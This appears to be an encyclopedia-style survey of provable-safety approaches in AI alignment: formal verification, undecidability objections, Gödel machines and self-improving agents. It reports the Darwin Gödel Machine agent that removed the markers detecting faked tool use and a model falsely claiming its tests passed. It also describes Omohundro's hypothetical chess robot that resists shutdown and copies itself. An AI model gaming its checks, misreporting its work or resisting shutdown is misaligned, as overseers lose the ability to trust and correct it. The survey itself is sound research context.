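# Hopes for provable safety in AI alignment before 2023

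## What a proof of safety establishes

Provable safety is the aim of proving mathematically that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will keep to limits its designers have written down. Between the 1990s and 2022, several groups in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, hoped to rely on such proofs for the safety of very capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, until 2013 the Singularity Institute) worked towards what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wanted proven limits on what autonomous systems may do and which resources they may use. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, aimed for machines that people would provably be better off having.

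Much of the hope for provable safety was modeled on formal verification, which means mathematically proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system meets a written specification. Engineers had done this for some chips and, by 2009, for the core of an operating system. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the best technique then available for guaranteeing that a system is safe. The value of such a guarantee depends on the model and specification used in the proof.

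### The parts of a safety proof

A safety proof has four parts. The system is the program or control rule in question. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment the system runs in. The specification is the exact statement of the property to prove. The derivation is the chain of logical steps from the system and the world model to the specification.

A robot that drives straight at a wall illustrates the parts of a safety proof. Its control rule is to brake fully as soon as its sensor detects a wall. In the world model, the robot moves at 2 m/s at most, its brakes act at once and slow it by 4 m/s every second, and its sensor detects any wall 0.6 m ahead. The specification is that the robot stops before it touches the wall. For the derivation, let v be the speed and a the braking rate. The robot stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2a)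 metres. That is 4/8 = 0.5 m at 2 m/s, and less at any lower speed. Since 0.5 is less than 0.6, the robot always stops in time.

If somebody mops the floor, the brakes slow the robot at only 2 m/s², and it needs 1.0 m to stop. It has 0.6 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still valid, because it established only that the robot stops in time if the brakes deliver 4 m/s². That condition is false on the wet floor, so the theorem doesn't imply anything about whether the robot stops in time there.

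Real verification work has the same shape with more in the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, wrote their theorems in the form F → [α]G: every run of α that starts in a state where F holds ends in a state where G holds. Here α contains both the robot's control rule and the physics of its motion. They also allowed for a delay ε before the controller next reacts, during which the robot may still be accelerating at a rate A. With b for the braking rate, the distance it then needs is

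v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The added term is the distance the robot covers during the delay, plus the extra braking distance it needs because it has sped up in that time. If the robot at the wall can accelerate at 1 m/s² and has a delay of 0.05 seconds, it needs 0.63 m to stop. Its 0.6 m sensor range is then too short even on a dry floor, which the first proof did not show.

A test of the real robot includes whatever physics the designers forgot, so one run on the wet floor would have exposed the problem that the proof could not. But a test covers only the runs carried out, and a hundred good stops on a dry floor do not show what happens at an untested speed. A proof covers every speed in the range, and Mitsch and colleagues kept their bounds as symbols so that one theorem would hold for whole families of controllers. They note that testing and simulation can find bugs but not rule them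 out, and that verification can rule out bugs in a model but not show that the model is realistic. Their partial remedy was a monitor that checks, while the robot runs, whether its motion still fits the model.

The specification can go wrong too, even when it sounds obvious. Nobody can prove that a robot will never be in a collision, because something else may hit it while it is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved "passive safety", which means that no collision happens while the robot itself is moving. But a robot can satisfy that and still stop in front of something that has no room left to brake, so they also proved a stronger property, that the robot leaves the other party enough space to stop. The proof of passive safety assumes only a known top speed for the obstacles, while the proof of the stronger property also assumes their minimum braking power and longest reaction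 time.

The operating-system core is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central program that controls access to a computer's hardware. In Klein (2009), its developers reported a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, always follows its specification. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct, and proved everything else. On some processors they no longer need to assume that the compiler is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly for one processor family and about 1,200 lines of boot code as assumed correct, along with the assumption that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The developers' proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in their model of the hardware, which they know omits some, including timing. They reasonably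 regard the list of assumptions as a strength, because a sceptic can examine a few explicit assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. They also warn that users may expect things of the kernel that the proven properties do not capture.

### Three ways a guarantee fails

Cryptographers have longer experience than AI researchers with the limits of proofs. In October 2013, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* used examples from cryptography to explain why MIRI had claimed in its slogan about proof only that a proven system "might work".

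A proof may rest on an assumption nobody has proven. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by a public number n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse this efficiently can also factor n efficiently. People described the scheme as "provably secure" because factoring large numbers seems to be hard, but no one has proven that it is. If somebody finds a fast method, the encryption will no longer be secure, even though Rabin's theorem will still be true.

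Attacks can also come from outside the specification. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, soon pointed out that Rabin's scheme can be broken if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice. The attack uses the reasoning behind Rabin's proof. Suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 2, squares it and asks the user to decrypt 4. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the user can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the answer is 9, the attacker subtracts 2 and gets 7, a factor of 77. The attacker can also find a factor from 68, and after 2 or 75 tries again with another number. The theorem didn't rule out this attack because it covered only an attacker who has nothing but the encrypted message.

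In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages that came back after failed attempts. Side-channel attacks go further and use the physical machine, such as its power consumption or the radiation it gives off while it computes. Omohundro cited an attack in which one virtual machine extracted a decryption key from another on the same computer through traces in the processor's shared instruction cache. He concluded that an AI system with a motive to break its constraints would not just stumble on the states in which the model used in a proof misdescribes reality, but would look for them.

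Sometimes the derivation itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues proposed a new kind of digital signature, OMS, and proved it secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, because the four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. No one has measured well how often this happens. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews mathematical papers, thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong, according to a remark by Richard Hamming quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. That is an anecdote about proofs written for human readers, and machine checking removes most of this risk. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about its assumptions first. The cryptographic record gives this advice some support, since OMS was the only one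 of MIRI's cases that failed because of a faulty derivation.

### The objection from undecidability

All of this assumes that someone can find a proof about an intelligent machine. One reason to doubt this is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property, and "never harms a person" seems to be one.

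Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into an argument about AI. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a given program will harm people. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker exists. They then assumed that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and concluded that no one can guarantee its containment. They set formal verification aside because it works for highly restricted classes of programs, and they thought that problems such as epidemics and climate change rule out such restrictions. Shane Legg, later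 a co-founder of DeepMind, had raised a related worry in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He argued that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers care about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A designer who wants a proof of safety can write the program so that one is possible. The designer can also build an AI that does not run arbitrary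 subroutines, which removes the assumption behind the argument that superintelligence cannot be contained.

The reply seems logically sound. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make the same point constructively, arguing that no one can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but designers can assemble provably aligned systems from a finite stock of proven operations. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, went further and disputed that Rice's theorem applies in general to the traits people want in machines. But the reply does not include a proof about any capable system, and CSER granted that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice. The objectors' position was also less absolute than their title. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues had already observed that people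 run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that nothing terrible will follow. They doubted only that the same confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

A newer version of the objection concerns machines that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment, but claims that no algorithm can tell from this certificate whether the system will still be safe after it next changes itself. But that theorem, too, is about all systems, so it doesn't rule out guarantees for particular ones. A robot that keeps rewriting its route planner but cannot change its braking rule would keep its guarantee through every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita considers such shields a sacrifice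 of generality. The disagreement is therefore about how much freedom a useful machine needs, which computability theory cannot settle.

### What "provable" has meant

The word has covered four different claims in the alignment literature, some of which rely on three terms from decision theory. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. A reward is a number that a system receives after it acts, and its designers build it to maximize this number over time. The expected utility of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a delivery is worth 1 to the robot's owner and a crash is worth −200, and that at 2 m/s the robot crashes only when the floor is wet, which happens one day in a hundred. Driving at that speed then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so the owner should leave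 the robot parked.

No proof can fully guarantee how a machine will behave in the physical world, although most people take "provably safe" to mean that the machine will not hurt anyone. Omohundro held that engineers can constrain a purely digital system precisely but a physical one only with some probability, since a cosmic ray may flip a bit in its memory.

A claim about the program's internal structure is more modest, for example that the program will accept only changes to its own code that preserve its goals. MIRI, whose staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", thought Yudkowsky had probably meant something like this.

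Russell and his colleagues proved another type of theorem, about idealised games. They described a person and a robot as two players, wrote down what each knows and wants, and worked out the robot's best policy, for instance when the person can switch it off. The proof guarantees the result for any players who fit the description, but whether an actual person or robot fits it is an empirical question.

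Finally, a proof may cover only one component of a larger system, as the seL4 proof does. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole artificial general intelligence and suggested that perhaps only the top control layer could be formally proven correct. Such a theorem can be sound while most of what matters depends on the other parts. For example, a proof that a robot's brakes work does not show that the robot will deliver the right medicine.

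## Proving that an agent keeps to fixed limits

A modest guarantee about an autonomous agent is that it will never do certain listed things. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out how a program could keep to such a list. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They worried about machines that follow orders too literally. A construction robot told to fill a pothole might fill it and leave its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a highway. A software robot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete somebody's only copy of a manuscript. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe.

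### Constraints on a planner

Their agent was a planner, a program that takes a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action comes with a list of its effects. Weld and Etzioni added constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement about the world that may contain variables. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every way of replacing the variables in C with particular objects, a statement that is true at the start is still true after each action.

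One of their examples was

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where f can be any file and ∨ means "or". If a file exists on the disk or has a copy on tape, the agent may not bring about a state in which neither is true.

Since the definition refers back to the starting state, the agent only has to avoid new violations. If a constraint protects the privacy of a user's files and one file is already public, the agent can leave it public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other. Constraints that require an agent to make something true may conflict, and no general procedure can decide whether a set of them is consistent.

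Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Suppose the softbot has to free disk space and considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a manuscript. This would break the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape, which is the case here.

The planner then has four possible repairs. It can disavow an effect that was already true at the start, because then the action does no new damage, but that doesn't work here because paper.tex exists. It can confront a conditional effect by making sure the condition is false when it acts. For example, copying a file into a folder overwrites another file only if the two have the same name, so a planner could rename the copy first. But "rm" deletes its target unconditionally. The third repair is to evade the damage by making sure that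 the constraint will still hold after the action, in this case by archiving paper.tex to tape before deleting it. If the planner can't do that either, it must refuse the action and look for another way to free space. If there is none, the softbot turns down the request, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over orders.

The test is fast, taking time proportional to e × c for each constraint, where e is the number of elementary facts that the action changes and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint. With three effects and the two-part constraint above, it takes about six comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer plans to examine, but it may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and the search may never end.

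Weld and Etzioni had considered a more ambitious design, in which the agent proves before each action that the action is harmless. This would have needed a logic that can describe events over time, and they called the idea elegant but computationally intractable. They also decided against giving the agent a numerical measure of harm, because it might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Instead they restricted how harm could be described to the agent so that a quick check was enough. As a result, the check covers only harms listed in advance, and the agent can't weigh a small harm against a large benefit.

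Weld and Etzioni defined a weaker constraint, restore(C), for changes that are acceptable as long as the agent undoes them. For instance, a softbot may have to decompress old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards. Whatever part of C was true at the start must be true again at the end of the plan, unless the goal itself rules that out. The agent first plans how to reach its goal, then adds steps to clean up, and abandons any cleanup it can't manage. It may therefore leave a permanent mess even when another way of reaching the goal would have avoided one, because it doesn't go back and change its choice. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, probably because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

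The guarantee for dont-disturb depends on the standard assumptions of planning research at the time: the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and each action has exactly its listed effects. A softbot that archives paper.tex and then deletes it loses the manuscript if the tape drive is faulty or a colleague wipes the tape, even though its plan passed every test. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. They had little hope for the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction, because an agent in a complex world might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

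### Agents that are uncertain

One reply to the call to arms assigned probabilities to the effects of actions instead of assuming they were certain. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presented an algorithm that lets users forbid or require behavior, and proved that it obeys these constraints. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gave a fuller account of the method and of Electric Elves, the system that used it. Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California that rescheduled researchers' meetings, ordered their meals and offered them as speakers. Ten people used it heavily in the second half of 2000, when it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The agents often did not know where their users were or whether they would turn up to a meeting.

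Scerri and colleagues modeled each decision as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. Users could forbid or require a state, or an action in a particular state. The agent's probability of ever reaching a forbidden state or taking a forbidden action had to be 0, and for a required state or action it had to be 1. Some users forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some forbade them from making certain decisions without asking.

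The usual way to solve such a model is value iteration, which assigns each state the total reward the agent can expect from there and recalculates these values from those of the following states until they settle. Scerri and colleagues added to each state a flag for whether the agent might break a prohibition from there, and the set of requirements it is sure to meet from there. A state gets the flag if it is forbidden, or if the agent's best action there is forbidden or has any chance of leading to a flagged state. The agent compares actions by the flag first, then by the requirements and only then by expected reward. It therefore prefers an action with a reward of 1 and no chance of reaching a forbidden state to one with a reward of 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one.

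A proof by induction, on the number of steps between a state and the nearest violation, shows that an agent breaks a prohibition with probability zero if and only if it starts in an unflagged state. The extra computing time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the agent obeys the prohibition and can notify the user.

A calendar program can easily keep the probability of a violation at zero, because it chooses the new time of a meeting itself and can simply never choose noon. This is much harder for a robot, whose wheels may slip and whose sensors may fail. A realistic model of these faults gives almost every bad state some positive probability, so almost every action is flagged, and the algorithm then decides by the other two criteria. Because the flag shows only that a violation is possible, the algorithm treats a one-in-a-million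 risk the same as an even chance unless the reward reflects the difference. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are right, but the designers had estimated them from a rough model of their colleagues' habits.

### Agents that learn

Learning raises another problem because it changes the program, and a proof applies only to the version that was proved. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, took up Weld and Etzioni's challenge for agents that change their own plans. She thought Asimov's law too general to implement directly and replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file." Her agents check after each change whether the properties still hold.

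In Gordon's work, a plan is a finite-state automaton, a table that gives the next state for each state and each combination of actions. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach and reports any violation of a required property. Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The first rover collects samples and hands them to the second, which takes them to the lander. One property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the first rover has delivered, the lander eventually receives something. The designers verify the plans before the mission. The agents then adapt their plans by small random edits. After each edit, an agent either rechecks the plan or relies on a theorem that the edit is safe.

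The theorems matter because the time for a full check grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon proved that any edit that only removes options preserves every property. The new plan allows only action sequences that the old plan allowed, so any property that all the old sequences had still holds. When the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can remove "transmit" from its plan without rechecking its properties. The learner must separately check that the plan still allows some sequence of actions, because an empty plan satisfies every property.

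Adding an option, however, can break any property. An edit may also redirect an action so that the agent stays in its current state or moves to one it could already enter directly. Such edits make nothing newly reachable, so they preserve properties of the form "this never happens", but they can break properties of the form "this eventually happens". For example, if a rover's plan now lets it wait at the lander forever, the next delivery may never happen.

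For edits that might be unsafe, Gordon wrote algorithms that check only what has changed. If an edit allows one new action in one place, the agent only has to check that this action isn't forbidden. She tested the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents with up to 45 states each, whose combined table had more than a million entries. One algorithm was up to half a billion times faster than a complete check. The fast check for "eventually" properties sometimes rejects safe edits, which makes the agent less flexible but not less safe.

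This answers the objection that a proof can't survive learning, but only for a narrow kind of learner. The agent makes one edit at a time to a table that a person could in principle read, and Gordon assumed that its environment changes gradually. She left repairing plans that fail the check to later research. The proofs also cover only which actions can follow which, so if the second rover's arm sticks and the rover delivers later than the plan records, the lander may still receive and transmit at the same time.

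### Omohundro's scaffolding

None of these agents had any reason to work against its limits, but Omohundro expected that advanced systems would. In a set of slides, he imagined a chess robot that maximizes the summed ratings of the opponents it beats. The robot will resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to get more computers and copy itself onto them, because that means more and better chess. He stated these tendencies as theorems about perfectly rational systems, assuming, for example, that the system's mind is separate from its environment and that changing itself has a cost.

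He proposed restricting the first systems in these respects. Designers would prove that a program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. They would also prove that any computation the program starts obeys the same limits, since otherwise the program could launch an unrestricted copy of itself. Designers can state all these limits in terms of processors, memory and signals, without defining harm.

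Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, called such systems "provably safe but limited" and proposed using them to help build more powerful ones. His blog post *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compared the early AI systems to the wooden forms that ancient builders used for stone arches. A stone arch is stable only when complete, so the builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it once the arch was finished.

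In the slides, the first system, S₁, runs on standard hardware. People use it to design S₂, which has fewer restrictions and stronger guarantees, and to design better hardware for S₂, whose behavior is easier to model formally. S₂ improves on these designs and helps to build S₃, and so on. Each system's creator supplies the proofs about it, so S₁ would prove that S₂ is safe. Omohundro thought people would need this help because the analysis gets deeper as systems get smarter.

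Omohundro added that "proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model" and that nobody had designed current hardware with accurate formal models in mind. The proofs about S₁ are therefore the least reliable in the sequence. This matters because he wanted S₁ to design chips, prove theorems about a more capable successor and plan a "global immune system" against dangerous machines, which is work for a very capable system. He didn't show that a system limited enough for the proofs about S₁ could also be capable enough to prove theorems about its successor.

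Human values first come in at S₁. Proving its limits doesn't require a formal account of them, but one of its first tasks is to help design human utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what people want. The immune system also requires a partial account of human values, because Omohundro hoped that surveillance could be restricted to "precisely specified classes of dangerous behavior", and somebody has to decide which behavior counts as dangerous. Proofs about hardware and resources might still be enough for S₂. But each stage removes restrictions, which makes a system's safety depend more on its goals, so later proofs need a specification of good goals.

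People would not have to trust S₁ to use its proofs, because a small, simple program can check a proof found by a much more complicated one. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark relied on this in a 2023 paper. But a proof checker can't establish that a utility function describes what people want. Omohundro acknowledged that formalizing human strengths and virtues would require much more research. If S₁ got them wrong, it could do great harm without breaking any of its proven limits, because people would build its mistake into S₂.

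## Self-improvement allowed only after a proof

Omohundro wanted to restrict how the first advanced systems could change themselves. Yudkowsky instead considered an AI that could rewrite any part of its own code and use each improvement to find the next. He wanted to know how its goals could survive thousands of rewrites, and he proposed that the AI prove each change correct before making it. He developed this idea in a mailing-list comment of 2005, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), and in blog posts of 2008.

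### The argument from accumulating error

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a machine with access to its own code could remove any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's goals does not imply wanting to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people don't die. Similarly, an AI that cares about people would reject a rewrite that made it stop caring, because it judges rewrites by the goals it has now. But it could still change its goals by accident. It would then judge further rewrites by the altered goals and have no reason to restore the old ones.

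Even a small risk of such a mistake can add up over many changes. If each change has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that n changes all go well is 0.999ⁿ. For 10,000 changes, this is about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance that all 10,000 go well, the risk per change would have to be about one in a million.

Such a low risk is hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that a change causes a failure less than once in a million runs, the AI would need about three million test runs without a failure, under conditions like those it will face later. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that statistical tests are unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals.

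Yudkowsky pointed out in 2005 that proofs are not certain, since the axioms may be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided that a machine checks every step. The remaining risk lies in what all the proofs share, such as the axioms, the checker and the specification. If there is a 1% chance that one of these is wrong, an AI that makes 10,000 changes relying on them still has a 99% chance of making every change safely.

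Yudkowsky's example was verifying computer chips. A chip with 155 million transistors has to be right when it leaves the factory, because the maker can't patch it afterwards. People can't reliably check a proof of ten billion steps, and programs couldn't find one unaided because there are too many possibilities to search. Engineers therefore choose lemmas (intermediate results), and the computer verifies the proof. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do both jobs, with the inventiveness of a human mathematician and the reliability of a machine. He admitted that this would require an AI about as capable as a person, but building one was the aim anyway.

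The argument works best for changes that leave the specification alone. If the AI replaces a sorting routine with a faster one, it can prove that both always give the same output. The chip that runs the program is also an unusually predictable environment, as Yudkowsky noted. But if the AI replaces the part of itself that represents the outside world, it may have to restate its goals in terms of the new representation. Each restatement brings back an independent risk of error, because a proof that the new code meets the restated goals would not rule out a mistake in restating them.

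### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had already designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) wanted to build a general problem solver rather than a safe AI. The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of its life.

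The proof searcher starts with six groups of axioms. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the machine gains from rewards and loses through its actions, how the environment may behave, the rules of probability and arithmetic, the machine's initial state, and the utility function. The environment axioms can be vague, for example that the environment follows an unknown program from a given class. Since the initial state includes the software, the searcher can prove theorems about the program it belongs to.

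The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and gives the shorter ones more time. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording an observation of the machine's own memory. The searcher looks for a proof of the following statement, where *switchprog* is a program that would rewrite the software:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

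Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and switchbit is a bit in memory that is 1 if the machine is to run *switchprog*. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. So the statement means that running *switchprog* at t₁ has higher utility than keeping the current software. Once the searcher has proved this, the machine sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ and runs *switchprog*, which may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

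If the machine keeps its current software, it will go on searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the expected total reward is 100 if the machine makes a rewrite now, but 103 if it keeps searching, because a better rewrite is probably close. The statement that rewriting now is better is then false, so if the axioms are true, the searcher can't prove it and the machine waits. More generally, Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has a higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce. The new software is not necessarily the best possible program. Schmidhuber assumed that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true of the actual machine and its environment, or the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

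The utility of a rewrite also depends on the changes the new software will make in turn. Schmidhuber therefore thought that one proof covers all later rewrites, although Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Yudkowsky's example of the pill follows the same reasoning. In a relaxed version, the machine may make any change that provably doesn't make things worse.

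The theorem holds for any utility function that someone can write down, so it does not make the machine safe. Schmidhuber gave the example of a task that rewards the machine for repeating the same pleasurable action as quickly as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and do nothing but repeat that action.

### What stops it in practice

One obstacle is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber proved that his searcher takes at most a constant multiple of the time that a suitable proof-writing program takes by itself, but the constant is roughly 1 divided by the probability that the searcher initially assigns to that program. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search could take about 10⁵⁰ times as long as the program. Schmidhuber expected the machine to improve its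 searcher, but it has to find the first improvement with the original one. He ended by asking which theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them.

Another obstacle is that some useful changes can't be proved useful, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies. Schmidhuber replied that the machine would ignore them, and that people couldn't prove them useful either. He thought other proofs might be easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

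It is much harder to prove that a change will make the machine act better in the world. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new tool for running tests, may just confuse the agent, depending on the model's training and the task. They concluded that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

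Physical hardware also makes errors. Schmidhuber thought that a realistic Gödel machine would therefore have to work with statements that are true only with some probability. This brings back Yudkowsky's problem in a milder form, because each rewrite has its own small risk.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can edit its own tools and working methods but not the language model it uses. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. This agent reads its own test records, proposes an improvement and programs it. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. It adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

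After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves contributed to these gains, since the best score on SWE-bench was 39.0% when the original agent had to design all the changes. It was 23.0% when the system always built on the latest working agent instead of using an archive. The best agent also did better with a language model not used during the search, solving 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But a run was expensive and took about two weeks, and the best closed commercial systems still scored higher.

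The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving even though only 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code. The agents could not change the program that tested them and discarded the broken ones, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on errors that nobody notices or can undo. Such errors seem plausible for a very capable AI whose goals have changed, but not for a weak coding agent. Later researchers have loosened these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

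Tests also miss errors that they don't measure. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The language model sometimes wrote that all its tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert special markers whenever it used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating tool use. After only two changes, one agent got the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the scoring code because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

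A proof alone would not have prevented this. If the specification had required only that no markers appear in the model's text, the cheating agent would have met it. The specification would also have had to define what it means to really use a tool.

Other researchers have tried to recover some of what the proof provided. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This approximates Schmidhuber's idea that the evaluation of a rewrite should take into account all the rewrites that follow from it.

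*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits accumulating error. The user chooses an acceptable probability, such as 5%, that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. The system divides this probability among all future changes. For example, it might allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first change and 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the system makes. But the tenth change would then be allowed an error probability of only about 0.005%, so it would need much stronger evidence, and the system will reject some real improvements.

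This addresses the arithmetic in Yudkowsky's argument, as long as the statistical tests are valid. But the guarantee covers only the objective that the user measures. The agent that removed the markers improved its score, so it could have passed the tests. A rare catastrophe might also never occur during testing. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their short demonstration did not show that the error rate holds over many changes.

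### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called OpenCog, had been the Singularity Institute's director of research in name, although he only directed OpenCog, which the institute helped fund in 2008. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, criticised the belief that building advanced AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. He said he had not found a clear argument for it and reconstructed one from conversations and online writings:

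1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI's design is provably Friendly.

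Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history. He considered a hard takeoff very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to go well if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

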